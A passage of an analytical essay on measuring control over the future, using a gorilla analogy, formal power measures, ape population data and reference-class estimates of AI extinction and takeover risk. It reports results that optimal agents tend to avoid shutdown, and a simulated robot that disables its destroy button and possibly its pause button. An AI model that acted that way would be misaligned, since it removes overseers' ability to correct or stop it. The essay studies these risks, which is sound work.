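These results depend on when one measures. A measurement over one step would miss the keeper. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and they describe an environment in which empowerment keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even. Measuring only the final location also ignores the first night, which the gorilla may have cared about. Klyubin and colleagues allow a version that uses the whole sequence of what the agent senses. The gorilla then has 2 bits again, because four different histories are still possible. The final location is closer to what people mean by control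 over the future, but the whole sequence captures more of the gorilla's life.

### What empowerment leaves out

Suppose a different keeper watches which site the gorilla sets off towards and carries it there. The gorilla's two-step empowerment is then 2 bits, the same as if there were no keeper, because the formula counts everything outside the agent as its environment, including other agents. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make this explicit for a person with a robot assistant by holding the robot's way of behaving fixed and building it into the rules of the environment. Empowerment therefore does not reflect the keeper's ability to stop cooperating tomorrow, which is what non-domination is about. Taking the lowest value across everything the keeper might do would give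 0 bits, but the result would be the same for a kind keeper and a cruel one.

A keeper might also work out where the gorilla wants to go and take it there before it moves. If the gorilla had wanted a different site, the keeper would have taken it to that one, so the outcome depends on what the gorilla wants. But its actions don't affect the outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

Empowerment also counts options that nobody wants. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a robot can either help a person reach any of four goals or let them flip seven switches unrelated to those goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment, while the help gives about 3.7. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would reach none of the goals. By the same reasoning, a caged gorilla with enough toys could have more empowerment than one living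 in a small forest.

*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. A gorilla that doesn't know about the keeper would believe it had 2 bits of control over two steps. People could make the same mistake about an AI, so their confidence that they are in charge is weak evidence that they are.

Because empowerment counts only effects the agent can sense, it leaves out anything that happens after the agent's death. Klyubin and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. In their example, a neurosurgeon may see you make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know that you control it if you never perceive the result. The restriction makes sense for a robot learning to use its own arms, but it is a drawback for measuring long-run control, since people plant oaks and write constitutions partly for effects they will not live to see.

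### Measures based on goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw a goal at random, in the form of a reward function R that gives each state of the world a score, and ask how well the agent could do from its present state s if it acted perfectly. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages this over many draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

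V* is the best total score the agent could collect from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before, so a value near 1 gives weight to the distant future. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each of the gorilla's sites has a random score between 0 and 1. A gorilla that can always choose among four sites gets the best of four draws, which averages 4/5. If the keeper moves it to the first site after one night and leaves it there, its POWER is (1 − γ) × 4/5 + γ × 1/2. This is 0.65 when γ is 0.5, but only 0.503 when γ is 0.99, and an animal with no choice would have 0.5. The keeper's control therefore reduces POWER more when later nights are given more weight. POWER avoids a sharp cut-off date, but choosing γ is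 another way of choosing a horizon.

Assuming that an agent acts perfectly can overstate its power. Turner and colleagues observe that some ticket would win you the lottery, yet nobody would say you have the power to win it. They therefore also define a version of power based on the best plan the agent actually knows.

Turner and colleagues' main result is that, in many environments where an agent could be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this result from perfect decision-makers to many other kinds. But Turner and colleagues say they do not yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER takes it from others. An AI could gain control over things that humans never controlled, which would not necessarily leave humans with less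 control.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that an AI could have the job of increasing. A goal, for them, is an event that a person might want, and V(g) is the probability that the person would bring about goal g if they tried. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ above 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles. In their own experiment it is 2. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

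We can compare the three measures on the gorilla by assuming it has one possible goal for each of the four sites, which is to end up there, and that ζ = 2 and γ is very close to 1.

| | Two-step empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keeper | 2 bits | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| Keeper always picks the first site | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Keeper picks a site at random | 0 bits | 0.5 | −2 bits |
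| Keeper carries the gorilla to the site it heads for | 2 bits | 0.8 | 2 bits |

The random keeper gives each site a probability of 1/4, so the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and log₂ of that is −2. Heitzig and Potham's measure is the only one of the three that distinguishes a predictable master from an erratic one. But all three give the gorilla with the obliging keeper the same value as the gorilla with no keeper.

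Heitzig and Potham deal with part of this problem. Their robot assumes that people plan for the worst it could still do, so it has a reason to make binding commitments, such as labeling its buttons and then following the labels. But when it calculates how much power a person has, it uses what it actually intends to do. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot that did not know where a person wanted to go learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way.

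Heitzig and Potham also report that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button, because people could not benefit from its help once they had destroyed it. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button as well. People could then reach more goals, but they could no longer change their minds about the robot. This is a serious flaw in a measure of control over the future, because the choice of whether to keep an AI running may affect the future more than all other choices combined.

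Nobody can calculate these numbers for humanity, or even for a real gorilla. They are still useful, because anyone who claims that a species has control must then specify over what period it has control and how they assume the stronger party will behave.

### The gorilla problem

In Russell's telling, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas have little reason to be pleased about it. The NZ Herald quotes the passage from his 2019 book in which he says that their species has "essentially no future" beyond what people allow it. The gorilla problem is whether humans can avoid ending up in the same position. Bostrom's version, that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, makes the comparison between two counterfactuals explicit. Put in terms of control, the argument runs as follows:

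1. The future of gorillas would be very different if people chose differently.
2. It would be much the same if gorillas chose differently.
3. This is because people are far more capable than gorillas.
4. A superintelligent AI would have a similar advantage over people.
5. So humanity's future would depend mostly on the AI's choices.

The case of gorillas is evidence for the first two steps. The third and fourth are premises of the second species argument, and the number of gorillas is irrelevant to them.

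The argument would fail if gorillas could determine their own future, or if people had little effect on it. It makes no prediction about population numbers.

The comparison is weaker as an example of losing control, because gorillas had little control over their long-run future to begin with. Before people dominated their forests, that future depended on the climate, disease and the spread of the trees they lived among, and gorillas made no plans about any of these. Humans then gained a control over gorillas' future that no one had held before. Gorillas never had the supremacy that Russell wants humans to keep. Humans decide a good part of their own future, so they would be losing much more. They are also better placed to see the loss coming and try to prevent it.

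### How many great apes are left

The IUCN lists every non-human great ape species as Endangered or Critically Endangered. The figures below combine its assessments, some about a decade old, with more recent reports on eastern gorillas.

| | Red List category | Estimated number in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | Critically Endangered | about 316,000 in 2018 |
| Eastern lowland gorilla | Critically Endangered | fewer than 7,000 |
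| Mountain gorilla | Endangered | at least 1,063 |
| Chimpanzee | Endangered | a few hundred thousand |
| Bonobo | Endangered | at least 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | Critically Endangered | about 105,000 in 2012 |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically Endangered | about 14,000 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically Endangered | fewer than 800 |

The IUCN puts the mountain gorilla in a safer category than the western gorilla, although western gorillas outnumber it by about 300 to 1. It considers how fast a population is falling as well as its size, and hunting, disease and forest loss have been reducing western gorillas quickly. Ebola alone has killed thousands of them. In Borneo and Sumatra, people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and oil palm, and have killed many orangutans where the forest still stands.

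Most of these totals are rough, because apes are hard to count in dense forest. Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda, where researchers have counted gorillas for decades, had no dedicated chimpanzee census until 2025. The survey team walked set lines through 321 square kilometers of forest and counted chimpanzees' sleeping nests, according to the Uganda Wildlife Authority's *PRESS RELEASE BWINDI CENSUS RESULTS* (2026). New Vision (2026) reported a result of 426 chimpanzees.

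### The recovery of the mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in only two places, Bwindi and the Virunga volcanoes, where Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) reports that the Virunga population grew from a low of 242 in 1981 to 480 in 2010 and 604 in the 2015–2016 census. A 2018 survey of Bwindi and the neighboring Sarambwe reserve found 459 more. Virunga National Park reports a total of 1,063, the sum of these two counts. IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018.

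That total is now several years old, though officials still use it. Researchers counted the Bwindi gorillas again in 2025, and a Ugandan official said in late September 2026 that preliminary results showed another increase, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* describes a rise from about 300 in 1990, but that baseline probably covers only one of the two populations. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) puts the whole population in the 1980s at just under 620. Some of the later rise may come from more thorough counting, but the two-and-a-half-fold growth in the Virungas is too large for that to explain.

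The Conversation attributes most of the increase in Virunga's gorillas to people, who monitored the animals, removed snares and treated respiratory disease. The gorillas did not start breeding faster, and a female usually gives birth only once every several years. Of the 604 gorillas there, 418 belonged to groups that were used to humans, so staff could follow them every day. The best evidence that this work made the difference is a 2011 study by Martha Robbins and colleagues, which compared these groups with the others over four decades. The gorillas that were used to people increased by about 4% a year, while the rest declined slightly. People had not picked the groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect where each group lived, but how well the gorillas did depended largely on how closely people looked after them.

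People can look after endangered gorillas very closely. Scott (2026) reports in *Endangered Mountain Gorillas See Rare Twin Birth in Congo's Virunga Park* that conservation staff stepped up their watch on a gorilla named Mafuko and her family after she gave birth to twins in Virunga National Park in January 2026. Twins occur in about 1% of gorilla births, and Mafuko's previous pair, born in 2016, died soon after birth.

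The number of mountain gorillas in the Virungas more than doubled, but they had less control over their future, because their prospects came to depend even more on human decisions. Those decisions could still harm them. TRT World's *Endangered mountain gorilla population recovers to over 1,000*, from 2018, mentions that Congo had invited oil companies to drill in Virunga National Park. The gorillas could not influence whether the companies accepted.

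Gorillas did affect the outcome in one way, by tolerating tourists who pay to watch them. Rwanda has charged most foreign visitors $1,500 for a single visit since 2017. If gorillas had attacked everyone who came near, there would be no such tourism and probably less protection. By the counterfactual test, their tolerance is influence, and perhaps a lot of it. But they did not tolerate visitors in order to save their species, so it isn't control, for the same reason that spreading seeds isn't.

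### Whether it matters that nobody targeted the apes

People have killed many individual apes, and Mafuko lost her mother to armed people. But no government has tried to eliminate gorillas the way some have tried to eliminate rats. A critic can say that apes are victims of neglect, so their case is weak evidence about an AI that pays close attention to humans.

Apes are still useful evidence about control, although this limits what they can show about hostility. Gorillas came to depend on people as a by-product of farming, hunting, mining and war, and hardly anyone chose that outcome. A farmer who clears a hillside for beans does not mean to decide the future of gorillas, but thousands of such decisions can determine it.

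When one species loses control, nobody else necessarily gains it. Humans could lose control over their future to a superintelligence with a plan, but many AI systems and companies could also determine that future together without any of them intending the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring human power, since humans can lose control through many small transfers that nobody finds remarkable at the time.

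### Whether conservation shows that powerful agents are kind

Human kindness has helped mountain gorillas survive. People who could have let them disappear spent decades protecting them, and some rangers died doing it. This is evidence against the claim that a more capable agent always destroys weaker species.

But people have been selective in their kindness. Eastern lowland gorillas belong to the same species as mountain gorillas and are no less intelligent or appealing, yet Deutschlandfunk reports that their numbers have fallen by about 60% in 20 years because of poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports that when the results of the 2018 Bwindi survey came out, the head of a veterinary charity called mountain gorillas the only wild great ape whose numbers were rising. One success among so many declines gives little reason to expect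 kindness from powerful agents in general, and AI systems may lack the sympathies that led people to protect gorillas.

Self-interest also played a part. The Ugandan official who spoke to Xinhua credited the growth partly to sharing tourism revenue with nearby communities, so that people see gorillas as a source of income and less as a threat. Another official, quoted by allAfrica, called gorillas "a key tourism asset". Some of this protection could weaken if tourists stopped coming, even if it is sincere.

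Kindness might do more for humans than it has done for gorillas, because humans can say which future they would prefer, while even the most devoted protectors of gorillas have to guess. A kind AI could ask people about their long-run hopes and act on the answers. Human choices would then make a large difference to the future, as the gorilla's did with the obliging keeper, but only for as long as the AI kept acting on them.

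### Whether making the AI gives humans an advantage

People are designing AI, whereas apes had no part in designing humans. Carlsmith raised this objection to the chimpanzee comparison, and of the three objections it matters most for control. Humans can influence an AI's goals, its abilities and whether anyone builds it. By the counterfactual test, they have a great deal of control over what kind of AI they will live with.

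People may have this control only for a while, though. The gorilla has four possible futures before the keeper arrives and one afterwards. If it could decide whether to let the keeper in, it would have more control than any real gorilla has had, but it could give up the rest of its control by letting the keeper in. People are in the same position if they might build a system that no one could stop afterwards.

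People who are able to choose may also choose badly, or fail to choose together. In an interview with the NZ Herald, Russell compared humanity to passengers on a fast bus heading for a cliff, with nobody planning to stop it. Companies and countries make decisions about AI separately, and each may expect a rival to go ahead if it holds back. A person who objects may have no more influence over the outcome than one voter has over an election.

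Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people really want, and he expects them to defer to humans and accept correction. He mainly wants to solve what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a machine does exactly what people asked for and the result is a disaster. The NZ Herald explains that solving this would also solve the gorilla problem, because AI and humans would no longer be in conflict.

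Avoiding conflict with people doesn't seem to be enough to keep them in control. An AI that correctly predicted what people wanted, and arranged everything accordingly, would have no conflict with them but would leave them little to decide. Deference is the more important part of the proposal. If people could change their minds decades later and the machine would go along with it, they would keep control in the counterfactual sense. Gorillas had no chance to build such deference into humans. Whether people can build it into a machine depends on whether they can check that the deference will last before they rely on the machine.

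## How the odds drawn from animal history depend on the measure

The animals that people cite in arguments about AI often do well on one measure and badly on another. The table below gives scores for five of them. The horse figures are for the United States, and the gorilla biomass is based on an assumed average of about 100 kilograms per animal, including the young.

| | Survival | Population size | Biomass (live weight) | Autonomy | Control over the future |
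|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City rats | Yes | Unknown, but reports rose in 11 of 16 cities | Unknown | Much self-direction, and people can't reliably take it away | None |
| Chickens | Yes | 27.6 billion | A little under 30 million tons | Almost none in either sense | None |
| Horses | Yes | Over 26 million in the late 1910s (farms only, with mules), about 6.6 million in 2023 | Unknown, but probably down with the headcount | Some self-direction, no non-domination | None |
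| Mountain gorillas | Yes | At least 1,063 | About 100 tons | Much self-direction, no non-domination | Some influence, no control |
| Rocky Mountain locust | No | 0 | 0 | None | None |

Treating these five animals as a sample gives very different odds depending on the column used. Four of the five survive, so a species would seem to have an 80% chance of surviving under humans. Only rats come close to non-domination, so the chance of keeping that would be 20%. The chance of controlling the future would be zero. These are not serious estimates, since all five animals are famous for being unusual.

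A species can survive with a depleted population. The number of horses on American farms fell by nearly 90%, but the species was never in danger. Senckenberg, a natural history museum in Frankfurt, reports that mountain gorillas have a recovery score of only 25% and still count as "Largely Depleted" after decades of growth. The Weizmann Institute points out that a species' numbers can fall too low for it to fill its ecological role long before it goes extinct.

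The biomass of chickens can grow faster than their population, because breeders can make each bird heavier. Chickens are also enormously numerous but have almost no autonomy, while the far fewer gorillas have a good deal of it. In the Virungas, the number of gorillas rose while their control over their future fell.

The locust's score depends on the date of the count. *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the spatial distribution*, a study of a Moroccan species, explains that locusts alternate between outbreaks and quiet spells in which local populations vanish or become very sparse. A count during the swarms of the 1870s would have put the Rocky Mountain locust far ahead of every other animal in the table. Anyone who knew this pattern could have taken a low count some years later for an ordinary quiet spell.

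All five score about the same on only one measure, control over the future. None of them had such control before humans became powerful, so we can't use them to estimate how often a species loses it.

### Six reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to draw odds from history more systematically by looking for reference classes, sets of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. He argues that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in similar cases and then adjust. He describes his own exercise as rough and treats its results as starting points.

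One of his six classes is newly capable species. The others are earlier inventions, AI systems to date, governments and companies, defective products, and other things people have said could cause human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. For each class he collected estimates of how often the new arrival causes extinction, what share of resources it captures, or both. He then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to those he found more informative and the most weight to the species class.

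He scored extinction and capture separately because neither matches existential catastrophe. Extinction leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Capture is too broad because an AI that ran most of the economy might conceivably leave people better off. He thought both were at least precise enough to compare with past events.

For newly capable species, he began with what humans have done:

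- Half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, and so did 67% of megafauna genera, which are groups of closely related species.
- About 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species died out over the same period.
- About 16% of all mammal species will die out within the next hundred years, on a projection from their current status.

He then divided these figures by eight, the number of great ape species, because as far as he knows the other seven have not exterminated anything. This turns 50% into 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. He also included mammals that people have introduced to islands, because they too arrive suddenly with new abilities. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters did not raise it.

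The division is reasonable for estimating what a clever new species usually does. It is harder to defend as a test of the second species argument, which concerns agents that can usually get their way, as a new species of gibbon could not. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans may be a special case because they are the most intelligent species. The undivided figures suit the argument better, but they all come from the record of a single species.

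His estimates of extinction in this class run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69% in his summary and 8.24% in the main text. The 67% is for genera, and the highest estimate for species is 50%. He also gives the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, which gives small estimates much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 0.11% is about 25%, while this method gives about 3%. For the whole class it gives 0.52%, less than a tenth of the ordinary average, so the choice of average affects the result almost as much as the choice of animals.

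For resources captured by newly capable species, his estimates go up to 50%, with a weighted average of 5.99%.

### The gap between extinction and control

Across all six classes, Freitas-Groff estimates a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070. He puts the chance that AI controls the resources humans now hold at between 5% and 60%. He was surprised to find control so much more likely than extinction, and calls this a distinctive result of the exercise.

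He set the ends of these ranges by judgment, but anyone can trace the averages he also gives. The figures below are his weighted averages for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. Those years begin when the AI arrives, so they correspond only loosely to the date of 2070.

| Reference class | Extinction | Capture of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 13.7% |
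| Defective products | 2.29% | not estimated |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Other posited extinction threats | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and companies | not estimated | 20.0% |

The gap does not come from animals, since leaving them out would have widened it. Newly capable species have the highest average for extinction and the lowest for capture. If he had used only that class, he would have found extinction slightly more likely than capture by the averages, and 37 times more likely by the geometric mean.

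The two averages are nearly equal partly because of how he handled time. An AI might change the world at the pace of a biological species and do almost nothing in fifty years, or at a pace set by its computing power, in which case it could do everything humans have done. For resources he gave the two possibilities equal weight, which halved his figures. The 50% at the top of his range is half of 100%, which is a guess that people will eventually use all of the world's land. His average for extinction fell by only a quarter. Without any adjustment for time, the average is somewhat higher for resources (12%) than for extinction (8.9%).

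The other classes produce the gap for reasons of their own. With inventions, he counted those that might have looked capable of ending humanity, none of which did. His formula gives the next such invention a chance of

1 ÷ (2 + 2n)

where n is the number so far. With nothing to go on it gives 50%, and with nine categories of invention it gives 5%, one of the figures behind his average. But several inventions did transform the world, so his estimate for transformation is higher. People could not have observed anything else, because nobody would be around to count the inventions if one of them had caused extinction.

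For AI systems, the extinction estimate extrapolates from a few dozen fatal incidents at most, and Freitas-Groff warns that none of the curves he tried fits the data. The capture estimate relies mainly on forecasts of how much work machines will do. It also contains an error, because the average of 30.5% is lower than the lowest estimate he reports for that class, 34.3%.

### Whether captured resources measure control

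In the species class, Freitas-Groff wanted to measure exclusion, or how much a capable species takes away from others. The answer for humans depends heavily on which resource he looked at. People and their livestock make up 0.016% of all living matter and 4% of animal biomass. People use about half of the world's land. Wildlife populations have fallen by 69% on average since 1970, and by 91% if he projects the same trend further back. The largest of these figures is more than 5,000 times the smallest.

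None of these measures quite reflects who has control. People don't farm the forest where mountain gorillas live, so it isn't counted as land that humans use, yet people decide whether it stays a forest. City rats, by contrast, live entirely on land that humans have taken over but do as they like there.

Share of work or resources is an even weaker stand-in for control when applied to AI. AI systems could do most of the work in an economy while people still chose what to produce and could switch the systems off. Similarly, governments in the United States spend over 40% of national income, but much of that goes back to citizens, who can vote the government out. An AI might also need very few resources to take control, if it held the right ones. Whoever runs a country's power grid has leverage over everyone who uses electricity, however small the grid's share of the country's wealth.

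His figures for resources also combine two kinds of number. He estimates a share of resources for governments and a probability of transformation for inventions, and he acknowledges that these are quite different. An average capture of 20% could mean that AI is certain to take a fifth of everything, or that it has a one in five chance of taking it all. Humans might do well enough in the first case, since they would keep four-fifths, but in the second they would face a substantial risk of losing everything.

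Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should fall between his two ranges. If extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, as he assumes, the risk must be at least as high as the risk of human extinction. But an AI's expected share of resources doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. If an AI were certain to hold only a tenth of the world's resources, but that was the tenth that mattered, its expected share would be 10% and disempowerment would be certain.

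### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Those estimates for species begin with the damage humans have done. Some optimists about AI begin instead with the many species humans have helped or left alone. They argue that when powerful agents have conflicting goals, their relations nearly always settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. They conclude that an AI whose goals differed from ours would be unlikely to exterminate or subjugate us.

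Bees are their main example of mutualism. People need pollinators, so they have good reason to protect bees. Had bees in 10,000 BC foreseen the rise of humans, they might have wrongly expected to be wiped out. Even natural enemies can coexist in this way. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the monkeys' young, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys.

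Jellyfish illustrate avoidance. They sting swimmers, and people could kill vast numbers of them, but swimming somewhere else is easier. Rival companies and criminal gangs also tend to avoid wars of extermination, because a desperate opponent can do a lot of harm. Plankton illustrate indifference, since most people never think about them. The optimists accept that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rain forest species, but they think such cases are a small fraction of all relations between species.

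They also deny that greater capability changes these odds. A very capable AI could exterminate people more easily than a less capable one, but it could also more easily avoid them or work with them. Greater capability might even help cooperation most, because AI and humans can talk to each other, unlike people and ants.

The ability to destroy something isn't a reason to destroy it. But greater capability helps with some options more than others. Swimmers could always avoid jellyfish, so better technology makes little difference there, but it can make extermination possible for the first time. Nobody could have cleared the rats from South Georgia before there were helicopters and modern poisons. More capable agents also take on larger projects, which use more land.

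The history of wild mammals fits this worry better than it fits constant odds. According to Our World in Data, wild land mammals weighed a total of about 120 million tons 100,000 years ago and 90 million tons 10,000 years ago. The Weizmann group's current figure is about 20 million. The total fell by a quarter in the first 90,000 years and by over three-quarters of the remainder in the last 10,000, as humans acquired farming, guns and engines. Human population growth explains much of this, but the population could only grow that large because humans had become more capable.

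### What to count

The claim that disaster is rare depends on counting species. Dirzo and colleagues give figures for both species and total weight in the same paper. About 1% of the roughly 70,000 vertebrate species that biologists have described are recorded as having gone extinct, at least in the wild, in the last 520 years. But 11,000 years ago vertebrates weighed some 300 million tons in total, almost all of it wild animals. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tons, and wild animals made up only 1% of it, or about 19 million tons. The total weight of wild vertebrates therefore fell by around 94%, though this figure covers a longer period than the extinction count and leaves out several groups, including birds and amphibians.

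Other choices give results in between, or worse.

| What one counts | What counts as faring badly | Share faring badly |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate species, last 520 years | Recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild | About 1% |
| Mammal species, next 100 years | Projected to die out | 16% |
| Megafauna species after humans arrived | Died out | 50% |
| Wild mammals by weight, last 100,000 years | Lost | About 85% |
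| Non-human great ape species today | Endangered or Critically Endangered | 100% |

Counting individuals instead of species can support either side. Most animals are tiny, such as plankton and mites, which makes indifference look even more common. Among birds, however, counting individuals makes farming look more common. The chicken is only one of about 11,000 bird species, but more than a third of all birds are chickens, based on 27.6 billion living chickens and the roughly 50 billion wild birds that Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021.

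Humans have much more in common with large mammals than with plankton. The usual threshold for megafauna is about 44 kilograms, which most adult humans exceed. Like other large mammals, people breed slowly and need a lot of food and space, traits that made these animals vulnerable when humans spread. Researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed to those extinctions. However, Freitas-Groff notes that the losses were several times heavier in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia, where large animals had lived alongside them for much longer. That difference is hard to explain by climate alone, and it suggests worse odds for humans if capable AI arrives quickly.

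Large mammals aren't a perfect match either, because none of them could negotiate or build weapons. Other human species could do more of what we do, but they provide too few clear cases for a base rate. Neanderthals disappeared after *Homo sapiens* reached Europe, and researchers dispute how much *Homo sapiens* contributed. The two groups interbred, so Neanderthals have living descendants even though the species is extinct.

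Including every species also brings in a great many that hardly deal with humans. Most deep-sea animals are safe from people mainly because people don't want anything where they live. Humans can't expect the same distance from AI, since people are building it to work in their offices, factories and armies. The cases that matter most are those where the stronger species needs what the weaker one has, because that is when its indifference is most dangerous. The Rocky Mountain locust, for example, died out after farmers moved into its valleys.

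### Whether domestication would be a catastrophe

The optimists expect some forms of mutualism with AI to resemble domestication, which they think need not be a catastrophe. Their example is the Bengal cat, which no longer has to spend energy looking for food and might reasonably be considered better off. AI could likewise "farm" humans in a way that lets them flourish more than they could alone.

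The Bengal cat is an odd choice of animal for this comparison. Breeders created it in the twentieth century by crossing house cats with wild leopard cats, so the breed never had an independent life to lose. The comparison also relies on welfare, but the broiler chicken, which farmers kill at a few weeks old, is as much a case of domestication as the pampered cat.

Domestication looks different on each measure. Most domesticated species have done very well in survival and population size. Their outcomes on self-direction range from tolerable to dreadful, and they have lost nearly all control over the future and freedom from domination. Someone who follows Carlsmith in treating permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe would have to count domestication as a disaster rather than a reassuring case.

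The optimists could answer that a comfortable life under AI would be better than the lives most people have had, and that it is perverse to call this a catastrophe. This position is serious, but it is a claim about what is worth having, and no count of species can support it. They concluded that subjugation is unlikely. But if subjugation means living under a power that one can't refuse, then a well-kept cat is subjugated, and much of what they call mutualism is also subjugation.

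### Whether to use analogies at all

Some critics think people should mostly stop comparing AI to animals. They complain that people choose an analogy for the picture it evokes and then treat it as an argument. One comparison likens training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear your face off as an adult. Someone with different expectations could have compared it to raising a golden retriever. We can't learn how an AI will behave from either comparison, but both can make people feel they understand it.

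In these comparisons the AI is the animal and people are its keepers, whereas in the gorilla problem humans are the animal. The same chimpanzee can therefore stand for a dangerous AI or for its helpless victims, which supports the critics' complaint. They would prefer arguments about AI itself. Developers train it on human writing, test it, and sell the versions that customers find useful, and no wild animal has had a history like that. The critics still accept analogies that merely explain an idea, and reference classes if someone has searched for all the relevant cases instead of picking the vivid ones.

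The usual reply is that every forecast compares the future to something. The AI that worries people does not exist yet, so nobody can study it directly. People who expect progress to be gradual and well supervised, as it has been with some other technologies, also rely on past cases but don't list them. Stating a reference class at least lets others see which cases it includes and add any that are missing.

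This reply is right but incomplete. Listing the cases does not stop each side from proposing the class that suits it, a habit that forecasters call reference class tennis. Freitas-Groff finds this objection "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise shows what a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number. Apart from figures he meant as upper limits, only the record of humans and megafauna gave him a chance of extinction well above half. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must rely on that record or on arguments that do not come from history.

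People can also argue that AI is too different from anything in the past for base rates to apply. They may be right, but someone who dismisses the survival of rats for this reason can't then offer the plight of gorillas as evidence of what superintelligence will do.

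## Which measure the debate about AI risk uses, and which it needs

People who give odds on the danger from AI are often estimating different outcomes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same week the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) quotes this warning under a headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The headline doesn't show that Hubinger was talking about survival and Christiano about control.

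In 2023, Christiano gave separate estimates for an AI takeover (22%) and for most people dying because of one (11%). He put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, which also covers wars and permanent dystopias without a takeover. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as his estimate of the danger.

Estimates of the same outcome may come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but names no date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together.

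### What counts as the catastrophe

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, by a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or by a dystopia that never ends. Potential is not one of the five measures. It depends on which futures are still possible and how good they would be, so two people could agree on every fact about an AI takeover and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

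Bostrom's definition does not mention humans. If people died out and the machines they had built went on to do something wonderful, intelligent life from Earth would arguably have kept its potential. Ord refers to humanity but says he doesn't mean to exclude worthy successors. Anyone who wants human beings in particular to survive is therefore using a different standard from both.

Carlsmith's argument uses control as its first measure and potential as its second. To get from one to the other, he estimated a 95% chance that the permanent disempowerment of more or less everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So he allowed a 5% chance that the future would still turn out well enough if humans lost control for good.

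Forecasters want outcomes that somebody could check, so they tend to count people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the killing of more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's own summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the median estimates by 2100 for all causes together. Experts put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%.

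These thresholds are clear, but humanity could suffer large losses without crossing either one. If people under AI had very few children, much as horses declined when farmers stopped breeding them, the population could fall from 8.2 billion to ten million. Nobody would have killed anyone, and far more than 5,000 people would be left.

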